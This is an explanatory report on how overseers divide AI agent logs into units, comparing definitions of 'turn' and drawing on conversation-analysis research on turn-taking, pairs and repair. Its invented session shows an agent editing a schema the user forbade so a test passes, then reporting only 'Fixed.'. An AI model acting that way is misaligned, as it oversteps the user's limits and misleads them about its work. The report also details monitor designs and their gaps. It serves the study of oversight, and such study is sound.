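# Dividing the behavior of AI agents into units for human oversight: what conversation analysis offers and where it stops

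## Why must an overseer divide an agent's behavior into units?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools may search files, edit code, run programs, send email or query a database. People who oversee agents label recorded behavior for training, approve or refuse actions, watch runs in progress and review finished runs. Each of these tasks requires a verdict on some piece of behavior, such as good or bad, allow or block. But an agent's log is one long string of messages, tool calls and results, with few obvious places to divide it. Someone must therefore first decide what counts as one item of behavior, and the same run can be judged a success or a failure depending on that decision.

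### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model, called the harness, takes the user's message, adds instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user. The message may be a report of finished work or a question.

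The loop has no fixed number of passes, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back control. The closing message often isn't the main product. For a software agent, that is usually the code it changed on the user's machine, so an overseer who reads only the messages misses most of what happened.

### An example session

The short invented session below contains most of the difficulties. The parser is the code that reads dates, the schema defines the database's tables, and UTC is the international time standard.

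| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| L1 | The user reports that the date test fails, asks for a fix, and adds that the agent must leave the database schema alone |
| L2 | The agent asks whether the dates are in UTC |
| L3 | The user confirms UTC |
| L4 | The agent searches the code |
| L5 | The agent reads the test |
| L6 | The agent edits the parser |
| L7 | The agent runs the test, which fails |
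| L8 | The agent edits the schema |
| L9 | The agent runs the test, which passes |
| L10 | The agent reports "Fixed." |
| L11 | The user objects that the schema was off limits |
| L12 | The agent reverts the schema |
| L13 | The agent edits the parser again |
| L14 | The agent runs the test, which passes |
| L15 | The agent reports what it did |
| L16 | The user accepts the result and asks for new documentation |

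The trouble is at L8, where the schema edit makes the test pass but breaks the condition the user set in L1. The user objects only after L10, and by L14 the agent has a fix that respects the condition.

### Four jobs that need a unit

Labeling for training means attaching scores to recorded behavior so that a learning algorithm can make the well-scored behavior more likely. In the setup of *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), each run gets a single score of 0 or 1 at its end, from tests that inspect the state of the environment and ignore the path that led there. The algorithm still has to spread that score over the agent's actions. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts two ways of doing so. Write $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the model gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. A trajectory-level method pushes the model in the direction

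$$\sum_t \hat{A}\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where the "advantage" $\hat{A}$ is one number for the whole run, roughly how much better it went than expected. A turn-level method replaces $\hat{A}$ with a separate $\hat{A}_t$ for each action, which it computes from an estimate of how promising each situation is.

In the example, the test passes at L14 and the schema is back in its original state, so an end-state check gives the session a 1. If $\hat{A}$ is positive, the trajectory-level method encourages the forbidden edit at L8 with the same weight as the proper repair at L13. If the run instead ended at L10 and the checker also inspected the schema, the score would be 0, and the harmless search at L4 would get as much blame as the edit at L8.

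People usually approve an agent's actions one tool call at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The two rates aren't comparable measures of vigilance, because most single commands are harmless, while a plan contains design choices that users may disagree with. People may also judge larger units more carefully, which would explain part of the gap.

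A controlled study in the same announcement is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it was about to make the default. Still, the artificial setting can't easily explain the decline within a session, because it stayed the same throughout. Dividing behavior into small units requires frequent review, which seems to wear down the overseer's attention.

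Live monitoring means following a run while it happens, with the power to stop it. The automated check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses two units, the tool call and the session. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "block" and "allow") judges individual tool calls before they run. The software counts blocks across the session, and after three in a row or twenty in total it stops the agent and calls in the human. Users also monitor runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, so both percentages would be lower if counted per tool call.

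Reviewers can sometimes read whole sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a model read its internal agents' completed sessions, including tool use and reasoning, and pass suspicious cases to people. But some reviewers have no sessions to read. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions, so in its autonomy study it rated 998,481 tool calls from that traffic one at a time.

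The study found that only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible. This rate is per call, so it doesn't show how many sessions contain an irreversible action. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a session of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They surely aren't, so the true figure could be far lower, but it can't be calculated from isolated calls. Anthropic also acknowledges that the sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence.

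### What researchers mean by "turn"

Most researchers and developers call their unit a turn, but they define it differently. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (Cho, Jeong and Park, 2026) produces synthetic conversations for training agents. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a company's chatbot for its employees. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated customers of an online payment service. *CLAWMARK* (2026) is a benchmark of office tasks that stretch over several simulated days. The table compares their definitions with the one from the training setup described above.

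| Work | What one turn is |
|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Any user message, agent message or tool call and output |
| *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* | One action by the agent with the observation it gets back |
| Piskala and colleagues | A user's query with the chatbot's response |
| Chuang and colleagues | The stretch from a user's query to the agent's next message to the user, with all tool calls in between |
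| *CLAWMARK* | One simulated working day |

By Cho and colleagues' definition, the example session has 16 turns, one for each line, or 25 if a tool's output counts separately from the call, which their wording leaves open. If a turn is one action with its observation, the session has nine, because nine lines contain a tool call. Chuang and colleagues would count three complete turns (L1–L2, L3–L10 and L11–L15), and L16 would start a fourth.

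These differences change what a published result means. One of the models that Chuang and colleagues tested reached the user's goal in 74.75% of conversations with one or two turns and in 42.75% of those with five or more. The additional turns there are further exchanges with a customer. In *CLAWMARK*, six of seven models scored lower on the second turn than on the first in tasks with exactly three turns, but the second turn is a new working day on which emails, files and calendar entries have changed without the agent's involvement. A reader who summarized both results as "agents get worse over multiple turns" would miss this difference.

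Some sources use "turn" inconsistently. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts actions as steps ("step t") but limits the same actions to a budget of "at most T turns". In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) say that an agent takes one action at each turn, but also that after a tool call the agent "continues its turn". L4 to L10 are seven turns under the first description and one turn under the second.

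Developers' manuals also use "turn" inconsistently. *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for its command-line coding agent, defines a turn as one call to the language model and its consequences. By that definition, the example has 12 turns if each call requests a single tool, because each of the agent's three messages also takes a call. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software likewise defines a turn as one pass through the loop. It gives an example of a short test-fixing session with four turns, where Bolin would count one. Later on the same page, a waiting message "starts a new turn", and the count of turns restarts within that turn.

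A developer who limits an agent to four turns needs to know which kind of turn the limit counts. If it counts passes through the loop, the run that begins at L3 stops after L7, just before the schema edit. If it counts exchanges with the user, the limit allows everything through L15.

The rest of this report uses six terms with fixed meanings. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually one tool call, and its result. An *agent turn* is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and returning control to the user. A *request segment* runs from a user's request to the agent's report that it is done, including any clarifying exchange in between. A *phase* is a series of consecutive steps guided by one subgoal or working hypothesis. A *trajectory* is the full ordered record of messages and steps in one run. A *session* is one continuous stretch of work between a user and an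 agent, usually containing several agent turns.

The example therefore has nine steps (L4–L9 and L12–L14) and three agent turns (L2, L4–L10 and L12–L15). Its first request segment is L1–L10. L6–L7, where the agent tries to solve the problem in the parser, would be a plausible phase.

### Five tests of a unit

A good unit for oversight should pass five tests:

- Observers agree on where it begins and ends.
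- An observer can judge it without the rest of the trajectory.
- It carries responsibility for the outcome, so that a bad result points to this unit and not to something outside it.
- It is available in time for the overseer to act.
- The overseer can afford to label as many of them as the job requires.

No unit in the example easily passes all five. Steps do very well on agreement because the software records each one, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one action. An agent can join several shell commands into one line, and Anthropic tells its classifier to treat that line as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does.

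Single steps are hard to judge in isolation. L8 is an ordinary file edit that is a violation only because of L1. Anthropic met this problem when it tested different inputs for the classifier. A version that received only tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

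Even with the user's messages, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. That is a small sample, with about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. In Anthropic's design, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control. If the schema is a file in the project, L8 would skip the classifier too, and the first check on it would be the user's complaint at L11.

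Assigning responsibility is harder. Piskala and colleagues group turns by the user's goal and count a goal as successful only if every turn in it succeeds. By that rule the date fix fails because the stretch L3–L10 went wrong, yet the same session passes the end-state check from the training example. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the strict rule covers the trouble the user had along the way and the end-state check covers only the result. Neither identifies L8, the only step that broke the condition. Piskala and colleagues do trace each failed goal to its earliest failed turn, but here that turn contains six steps.

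Their method also depends on boundaries that observers might dispute. A labeler must answer yes or no to whether each turn starts a new goal. L11 seems to continue the old goal. L16 both accepts the old work and asks for something new, so neither answer fully describes it.

Larger units also tend to reach the overseer late. The agent turn that contains L8 is complete only at L10, after the schema has changed. The agent can revert the change in this example, but on a live database the same edit might have destroyed records. To prevent such damage, an overseer has to act on a unit no larger than a step.

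Judging each step separately requires more verdicts than judging larger units. The example has nine steps but only three agent turns and one session, and real runs have hundreds of steps but only a handful of larger units. Overseers mostly handle this by having models do the labeling. Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast filter that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, then reasons at length about only the flagged actions, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4%. Piskala and colleagues have three language models vote, and ask human experts only when all three disagree. These methods make small units practical, but the overseer then has to know how far to trust the models' labels.

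### Units that participants make and units that software makes

Some boundaries in a session exist because the participants treat them as boundaries. When the user objects at L11, they treat L1–L10 as one unit, a request with a condition and a claim to have met it. L2 and L3 belong together because "UTC" would mean little without the question before it. Other boundaries exist only because a program wrote a record at that point.

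An agent's loop can stop before its task is complete. GitHub's agent software has one signal for "the loop has stopped" and another for "the agent considers the task fulfilled". The software always emits the first, but it emits the second only if the model explicitly marks the task complete, which it often doesn't do in ordinary chat. At L2 the loop stops, but neither party thinks the work is done. In GitHub's autopilot mode, if the model stops without marking the task complete, the software inserts an artificial user message telling it to continue. A script that divides logs at user messages would make a cut there, even though no user wrote the message. In Anthropic's software, the record that carries a tool result back to the model has the type "UserMessage", so such a script would find nine extra user messages in the example.

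Software can also erase a boundary that the participants made. In OpenAI's developer documentation, a message sent to an idle session starts a new turn, while a message sent during an active turn steers that turn. If the user had noticed L8 and protested at once, the log would show one turn where the example has two, although the user would have rejected the agent's work in both cases.

Logged units are exact, easy to collect and immediately available, so overseers will keep using them. The participants' own units are harder to identify from a record, and the participants may disagree about them. At L10, for example, the agent treats the request as finished and the user does not. Conversation analysis, a field that grew out of sociology in the 1960s, studies recordings of real talk to find out how speakers show one another where one unit ends and the next can begin. Its central subjects are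 how speakers take turns, how one action calls for another, as a question calls for an answer (the two form an "adjacency pair"), and how speakers repair trouble in hearing or understanding.

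## How do people in conversation mark where one unit ends and the next begins?

People in conversation usually coordinate their turns without deciding in advance how long each will last. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) tried to explain how in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, working from audio recordings of everyday conversation. They began with a list of facts that any explanation has to fit. One person speaks at a time for the great majority of a conversation. Overlaps are common but brief. Most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap or overlap. The length of turns and the order of speakers vary.

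Something in the talk itself must let listeners work out where a turn could end. They can't rely on the clock, because turns in conversation, unlike those in a timed debate, have no fixed length. Silence isn't a reliable signal either, because speakers also pause in the middle of sentences and the next speaker often starts without any pause.

### Units with a foreseeable end

According to Sacks and colleagues, speakers build turns out of *turn-constructional units*. In English, a unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Its essential property is that listeners can project its ending, or tell roughly from what they have heard what will complete it. Someone who hears "Could I borrow your" knows at least a noun is still to come.

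A *transition-relevance place* is a point where a unit could be complete and another speaker may start. A speaker who gets a turn is at first entitled to one unit, up to its first possible completion, though the turn can continue past that point. In one recording, speaker A asks whether B has been down here before and then adds "haven't you". B's "yeah" overlaps with the addition because B had correctly heard a complete question after "before".

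The main evidence for these units is that people's attempts to start a new turn cluster at points where the current speaker's sentence, clause, phrase or one-word unit could be complete. Two listeners also sometimes start at the same moment, which suggests that each has independently predicted the same ending.

The units have no mechanical definition. The word "what" can be a whole question or the beginning of a longer one. Intonation distinguishes the two, but a plain transcript doesn't record it. Sacks and colleagues did not explain how listeners predict where a unit will end, and hoped that linguists would find out. They claim that people treat certain points as possible endings, and support this with evidence of what people do at those points.

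### Who speaks next

At the first transition-relevance place of a turn, three rules apply in order:

- (a) If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by asking a question and using a name, that person has the right and the duty to speak next.
- (b) If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
- (c) If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue but doesn't have to.

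If the current speaker continues, the same rules apply at each following transition-relevance place until the speaker changes. In one transcript, Sara selects Ben under rule (a) by offering him something by name, and he accepts. He doesn't select a next speaker. After a pause, Sara starts again under rule (b) and offers the same thing to Bill.

The order of the rules affects people even when they don't use them. A speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do so before the first possible completion, because after that anyone can start. A listener who wants to speak has to start at that point, or the current speaker may go on and select somebody else. In groups of three or more, both pressures shorten turns. In a conversation between two people, a listener who lets one opportunity pass can be confident of getting a turn later, which makes long turns easier to hold.

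Speakers also mark the edges of their turns with particular words. "Well", "but", "and" and "so" let a speaker begin before having a whole sentence ready, and little is lost if these words overlap with the end of the previous turn. Tag questions such as "don't you agree?" mark the end of a turn. If a speaker reaches a possible ending and nobody takes over, the speaker can add a tag question, which selects a listener to speak next under rule (a) and lets the speaker stop.

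The rules also explain why silences of the same length can mean different things. A silence inside an unfinished unit is a pause, and others are at first expected not to speak during it. A silence after a possible completion is a gap, which people try to keep short. If nobody was due to speak and the gap goes on, it becomes a lapse, meaning that talk has stopped for a while. One transcript contains lapses of 14 and 90 seconds between two people who seem comfortable with them. Neither had just asked a question, so neither was failing to answer. After a question to a named person, even a short silence is that person's delay in answering.

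If a speaker stops and then resumes before anyone else talks, the gap after their turn becomes a pause within one longer turn. For this reason, Sacks and colleagues reject the idea that the speaker sets the boundaries of a turn and the others only recognize them. The speaker creates a point where the turn could end, and the others either start speaking there or let it pass. An observer can therefore identify possible endings as they occur, but often learns which one was the actual ending only from what follows.

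These rules are for conversation, and other kinds of organized talk have different ones. Debaters speak in an order fixed entirely beforehand. In a meeting, the chair has the right to speak after each of the others and can use that turn to pick who speaks next. Turns tend to be longer when more of their order is fixed in advance. Sacks and colleagues were certain that their model was wrong or incomplete in several respects, but argued that the correct model would also have the participants settle the length and order of turns as they go.

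### Why waiting for silence is too slow

Replies come so quickly that listeners have to start preparing them before the other person stops. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, a study of reply timing, puts the most common gap between turns at 100 to 300 milliseconds. It also cites laboratory evidence that people need at least 600 milliseconds to plan a single word, such as when naming a picture. To answer with one word after 200 milliseconds, a listener has to start planning at least 400 milliseconds before the other person finishes. A full sentence needs a much earlier start. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts the average turn at just under two seconds and the time to plan a sentence from scratch at well over one. Listeners manage this by switching from comprehension to production partway through the turn they are hearing.

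Early planning alone doesn't show that listeners predict when a speaker will finish. They could prepare a reply, hold it back, and start speaking when they hear the other person stop. People can react to a signal they expect in about 200 milliseconds at best, so an average gap of that length would just about allow this. Replies that begin before the speaker finishes are better evidence of prediction, because those listeners can't be reacting to the stop.

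Replies often begin just before the previous turn ends. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022), in *From text to talk*, measured 674,223 changes of speaker in two-party stretches of conversation in 24 languages. They found that 46% of new turns began in slight overlap with the end of the previous one, and that the mean gap was only 59 milliseconds. Their count includes short responses such as "mhm", which listeners use to let the other person go on. Because these need little planning, they probably make the mean gap shorter than it is for full replies, but listeners still have to sense where the speaker has reached a possible ending.

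Anthropologists had reported that people in some cultures leave long silences between turns and that people in others talk over one another. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) tested these reports in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* by comparing ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. According to a later overview, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the researchers video-recorded natural conversations, picked out yes–no questions that received a response, and measured the time from the end of the question to the start of the response.

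The mean gap between question and response was 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, averaging 469. In all ten languages, people tended to avoid both overlap and silence, and the same factors made responses faster. Responses came sooner when they confirmed rather than disconfirmed, when they included a nod or another visible signal, and when the questioner looked at the other person. Stivers and colleagues concluded that cultures share one system and differ only in tempo, and that people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of a quarter of a second feels to them like a different style of conversation.

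Yes–no questions are a special case, because the answer can be one word and the question makes it clear who should speak. However, a comparison of Dutch question–answer pairs with a random sample of speaker changes found no significant difference in timing, and the larger study of 24 languages found the same general pattern across all kinds of turns.

The range of tempo may be wider than the ten languages suggest. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in 62 cases from Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. About half of all silences in the same recordings lasted more than 900 milliseconds. The paper used different methods from the ten-language study and warns against direct comparison. Still, a rule that ended a unit after a fixed length of silence would divide Garrwa and Japanese conversations very differently.

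None of the timing studies tests whether observers agree on where the units lie. A researcher who measures the gap between a question and its answer has already decided what the question and the answer are. The studies cover informal talk in which people can hear or see one another continuously, so the millisecond figures don't apply to written messages.

### Pairs of actions

A turn is often too small to make sense without its neighbor, like the user's answer at L3 in the example session. The basic connection between turns is the *adjacency pair*. *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) defines it as two utterances by different speakers, placed next to each other in a fixed order, where the type of the first determines what can count as the second. For example, a greeting calls for a greeting, and an invitation calls for an acceptance or a refusal.

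Once someone has produced the first part of a pair, such as a question, the second part is due, and people can notice its absence and hold someone responsible for it. Schegloff calls this *conditional relevance*. People leave countless things unsaid at any moment in a conversation, but an answer is missing only after a question. The person who asked may repeat the question, ask whether the other heard it, or conclude that the other is reluctant or annoyed. A rule of this kind can hold despite many exceptions, because the way people treat the exceptions is evidence for the rule.

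This also explains how rule (a) works. Speakers usually select the next speaker by combining a first part with a name or a glance. When B answers A's question, B addresses A, but this gives A no special claim to the next turn. In several of the transcripts by Sacks and colleagues, a third person speaks next instead.

Pairs and turns don't always have the same boundaries. One turn can end one pair and begin another, as when a person answers a question and then asks one back. The user's message at L16 is similar.

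Many first parts allow more than one kind of second part, and people usually deliver these differently. Agreement to a request tends to come at once and in few words, while refusal tends to come late, after a "well" or a partial agreement, and with a reason. Conversation analysts call the first kind of response *preferred* and the second *dispreferred*. The faster confirmations in the ten-language study fit this pattern. Schegloff's *Opening Sequencing* traces the idea to a conference paper that he and Sacks gave in 1969. The terms describe how people build and time their responses, not what anyone wants. Acceptance is the preferred response to an offer of a second helping, even if the host hopes the guest will decline.

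A delay before a reply can be informative. Someone who asks a favor and hears nothing for a second may expect a refusal and rephrase the request before the other person speaks.

### One pair, eleven turns

The two parts of a pair don't have to be next to each other. Schegloff's *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007) describes how speakers can expand a pair before its first part, between its parts, and after its second part. The invented conversation below contains all three kinds of expansion.

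| Turn | What happens | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Ana asks whether Ben is using his ladder this weekend | Before the pair: question |
| T2 | Ben says he isn't | Before the pair: answer |
| T3 | Ana asks to borrow it | Main pair: request |
| T4 | Ben asks whether she means the long one | Inside the pair: question |
| T5 | Ana says yes | Inside the pair: answer |
| T6 | Ben asks whether she can collect it herself | Inside the pair: question |
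| T7 | Ana says she can | Inside the pair: answer |
| T8 | Ben agrees to lend it | Main pair: agreement |
| T9 | Ana checks that Saturday morning suits him | After the pair: question |
| T10 | Ben says it does | After the pair: answer |
| T11 | Ana thanks him | After the pair: closing |

T1 is a real question, but Ben can hear that it is leading up to something. If he needed the ladder himself, he could say so at T2, and Ana could drop the matter without making a request that he would have to refuse. This kind of exchange is called a *pre-expansion*, and its outcome determines whether the main pair happens.

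T4 to T7 contain two *insert sequences*. Ben starts the first at T4 to clarify the request, because he isn't sure which ladder Ana means. He starts the second at T6 to decide how to answer, because he won't lend the ladder if he has to deliver it. His agreement or refusal remains due throughout, so Ana would have reason to complain if he changed the subject after T7. She has no reason to complain at T4, because his question is a step towards an answer.

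The agent's question about UTC at L2 in the example session is of the second type, because the agent has understood the request but needs a fact before it can carry it out.

T9 to T11 are a *post-expansion*. The main pair is complete at T8, and Ana could have thanked Ben and stopped there. Instead she checks a detail that depends on his agreement.

These eleven turns contain five pairs. T3 and T8 form a complete exchange on their own, but without them the other turns are a puzzling series of questions about a ladder. Someone who judged T6 by itself might think Ben was being unhelpful, and someone who judged only T3 and T8 would miss the condition on which he agreed.

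Natural examples are usually shorter. In one transcript from Sacks and colleagues, Anna asks Bea whether last night was the first time she met a Mrs. Kelly. After a second of silence, Bea asks, "Met whom?" Anna repeats the name, and Bea says yes, answering the question from three turns earlier. Neither woman has trouble connecting the two.

An insert sequence is itself built from a pair, so speakers can expand it too. The structure doesn't limit how many turns can depend on one pair or determine where a sequence ends. At T8 the sequence is possibly complete, much as a turn is at the end of a sentence, and whether it continues depends on what Ana does next.

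### What a reply reveals about the turn before it

An observer who labels T3 as a request and T8 as its answer is making claims about what Ana and Ben were doing. Conversation analysts support such claims with the participants' own replies, which are better evidence than the observer's intuition. When Ben agrees to lend the ladder, he shows Ana that he took her turn to be a request. Ana needs to know how he understood her, and anyone with a recording can use the same evidence.

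The *next-turn proof procedure* is a way to find out what a speaker was doing with a turn by looking at how the next speaker treated it. It is especially useful where the wording is misleading. In one recorded exchange, a worker remarks that it isn't break time yet. Literally, this is information about the time, but a colleague hears a challenge to their right to stop working and retorts that they have finished their box, "so shut up". In another exchange, a boy tells his mother that he doesn't want his second piece of toast. She treats this as a request for permission, replying that she guesses he doesn't have to eat it.

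Participants' responses are also evidence of where units end, because participants have to act on those boundaries during the conversation. A listener who starts to reply after a clause treats that clause as complete. A listener who says "mhm" and waits treats the speaker as having more to say. Someone who asks "Did you hear me?" treats an earlier question as still open.

The participants in a conversation mark its units themselves. Sacks and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier research on small groups and interviews, which looked for units that a coder could recognize as complete without considering how others responded. They allow that those researchers may have had good technical reasons for this. Overseers who rely on logged units also have such reasons.

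This method gives weaker evidence than the word "proof" suggests. A reply shows how the next speaker publicly treated a turn, which may differ from what the first speaker meant or what the next speaker privately understood. For example, people sometimes pretend to miss a hint or answer an insult as if it were a joke. Short replies also show very little. Ben could have said "sure" whether or not he had registered that Ana meant the long ladder. Likewise, the agent's "Fixed." at L10 shows that it treated the user's message as a request to get the test to pass, but not whether it had taken in the condition about the schema. The last turn of a conversation has no next turn, so it lacks this evidence.

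The evidence improves when the exchange goes one turn further, because the first speaker can then accept or correct the other's understanding. If Ben's reply fits what Ana meant, she normally carries on, which is some evidence that they agree. If it doesn't fit, she can correct him.

### How speakers deal with trouble

*Repair* is the handling of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, and it includes much more than correcting mistakes. In a manuscript from about 1971, Sacks and Schegloff also include searching for a word, replacing one word with another, and sorting out simultaneous talk. People can repair any piece of talk, even when nothing is obviously wrong with it.

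Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, separate the question of who points out the trouble from the question of who fixes it. "Self" here means the person who produced the problematic talk, and "other" means someone else. This gives four combinations:

| Who initiates | Who repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | A speaker begins to say that Mittie died, breaks off, and says that it was Gordon, Mittie's husband |
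| Self | Other | A speaker can't think of a name, and the listener supplies it |
| Other | Self | Bea asks "Met whom?", and Anna repeats the name |
| Other | Other | A speaker says "Tuesday", and the listener says "Wednesday" |

Speakers repair their own talk much more often than other people repair it, partly because they get the first chances to do so. The first comes during the turn, where most repair happens, and another comes just after the turn's possible completion, before anyone else has begun. Other people generally wait until the turn is over, and even then they often only point to the problem and leave the original speaker to fix it, as Bea did. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks call this a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they again mean a feature of how people organize talk, not what speakers would like.

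When someone other than the original speaker initiates repair, they almost always do so in the very next turn, as Schegloff notes in *Third Turn Repair*. People who raise a problem of understanding also get priority when speakers compete for a turn. In one transcript, a person who starts to speak well after someone else still gets the turn, because it soon becomes clear that the late starter is asking about what was just said.

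These opportunities cover trouble that somebody notices straight away. A misunderstanding is harder to catch because the person who has misunderstood usually doesn't know it. Suppose Ana later asks Ben whether Friday is all right for the ladder, meaning that she would like to pick it up then. Ben thinks she means returning it and says she can keep it longer if she likes. Ana discovers the misunderstanding only when she hears his reply, and she can then say that she meant picking it up.

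This is *third-position repair*. The misunderstood turn is in first position, the reply that reveals the misunderstanding is in second, and the original speaker's correction is in third. According to Schegloff, it is the most common kind of repair that starts after the next turn. In English, the original speaker typically says "No, I mean ..." and gives a new version of the first turn, which the other person can then respond to.

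Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, treats repair at this stage as the last defense of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. Each reply routinely shows how its speaker understood the previous turn, so the previous speaker can check that understanding. If Ana had simply thanked Ben, she would have appeared to confirm his interpretation. They would have gone on with different plans, and later turns would not have routinely given them another chance to check. They would probably have discovered the problem on Friday, when Ana came to the door without a ladder.

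Repair is still possible after third position. If Ana had answered, puzzled, that she didn't have the ladder yet, Ben could have realized his mistake and said, "Oh, you mean picking it up." This is repair in fourth position, where the person who misunderstood makes the repair and then gives a new answer to the original question. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes fourth position as the last that the organization of repair provides, but also analyzes a rare case in which people deal with the trouble later still. By then the sequence is possibly complete, and the speaker explains what went wrong without setting up a new answer to the turn that caused it.

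This kind of correction depends on a reply that reveals the misunderstanding. If Ben had answered "Fine", which fits both interpretations, Ana would have seen nothing to correct.

### Repair in twelve languages

Most of the early findings on repair came from recordings of English speakers, so they might have reflected English-speaking manners. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined cases in which a listener signals a problem and the original speaker fixes it, using twelve languages from eight families and five continents. The languages included Argentine Sign Language, Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Yélî Dnye, a Melanesian language with no known relatives. For each language, the researchers filmed relaxed conversations between family and friends and transcribed around four hours. They took ten-minute segments from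 as many different conversations as they could, to avoid giving any one conversation too much weight.

A study of twelve languages found 2,053 cases of people signaling a problem with what was said in 48.5 hours of talk, or one every 1.4 minutes. Of the cases that didn't belong to an ongoing repair, 95% came within about four minutes of the previous one. Speakers of all twelve languages used three types of signal. An open request such as "Huh?" signals a problem without identifying it. A restricted request such as "Who?" identifies the missing part. In a restricted offer such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an understanding and asks for confirmation. These three types accounted for 92% of the cases on average.

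The choice between them varied with listening conditions. The estimated probability of an open request such as "Huh?" was 39% in ordinary conditions. It rose to 78% if there had been noise during the problematic turn, and to 76% if other talk had overlapped with it or the listener had been busy with something else. People apparently use the most specific form they can, and fall back on "Huh?" when they have caught too little to be precise. Dingemanse and colleagues regard this preference for specific forms as cooperative, because "Huh?" is the least work for the listener but makes the speaker repeat everything. The listener's signal and the speaker's solution together were, on average, about as long as the one turn they fixed.

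The study is strong evidence that this form of repair isn't peculiar to English. The twelve languages vary enough to make a shared cultural origin unlikely, and although five are Indo-European, the statistical models account for family relationships. The study counts only trouble that a listener signaled, so it doesn't measure how often people misunderstand one another. It leaves out repairs that speakers make to their own talk without prompting. It also leaves out third-position repair, where the listener sees no problem, so it doesn't directly test the theory's account of how people catch unnoticed misunderstandings. The study doesn't cover strangers, workplaces or written conversations either.

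The figures also depend on human judgment about what counts as a signal, a problematic turn and a solution. All the researchers helped develop the coding scheme, and they checked its reliability on a common set of English examples. They kept only the variables on which coders agreed at least 75% of the time or reached 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

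## Can annotators label conversational units reliably?

To use these units in oversight, someone has to find and label them in thousands of records, a task researchers call annotation or coding. Some of the strongest doubts about whether this can work come from conversation analysts.

### Objections to counting and coding

Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, raised problems with the numerator and denominator of any count, and with the range of talk the data come from. The denominator is the hardest problem. Suppose a researcher measures how sociable people are by counting their laughs per minute. Someone who listens to bad news for ten minutes without laughing isn't unsociable, because nothing invited a laugh. The right denominator is the number of places where a laugh would have been relevant, which the researcher can't identify without already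 knowing how laughter works in conversation. A related problem with the numerator is that a count of laughs leaves out silence after a joke, which is also an event.

In the example session, the agent takes nine steps and asks the user one question, which an overseer could report as one question every nine steps. A much more useful figure is one out of two, because arguably only two places called for a question. The agent asked about UTC at the start of the work but didn't ask about the schema before L8. The overseer has to understand the task to calculate this figure.

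Graham Button's *Going up a Blind Alley* (1990) criticized researchers who were building the findings of conversation analysis into computer programs. Chapman's *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules* (1992) summarizes the argument. A program's rules are written inside the computer, cause what it does, and can't be broken. People usually don't have the rules of conversation represented in their heads, and these rules don't cause behavior, but they still apply when someone breaks them. For example, you can refuse to shake hands with someone you have just met, but they may consider you rude.

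More important for labeling, Button argued that a reply can change what the previous turn counts as. Hirst (1991), in *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*, gives the example of someone who asks how to get to your place by bus. You can treat this as a request for directions or as a hint that they would like a lift, and your reply makes it one or the other. An annotator who labels each turn by a fixed rule before seeing the reply will get some of them wrong. Button also pointed out that the rules of turn-taking don't specify how to recognize a transition-relevance place, which people work out case by case.

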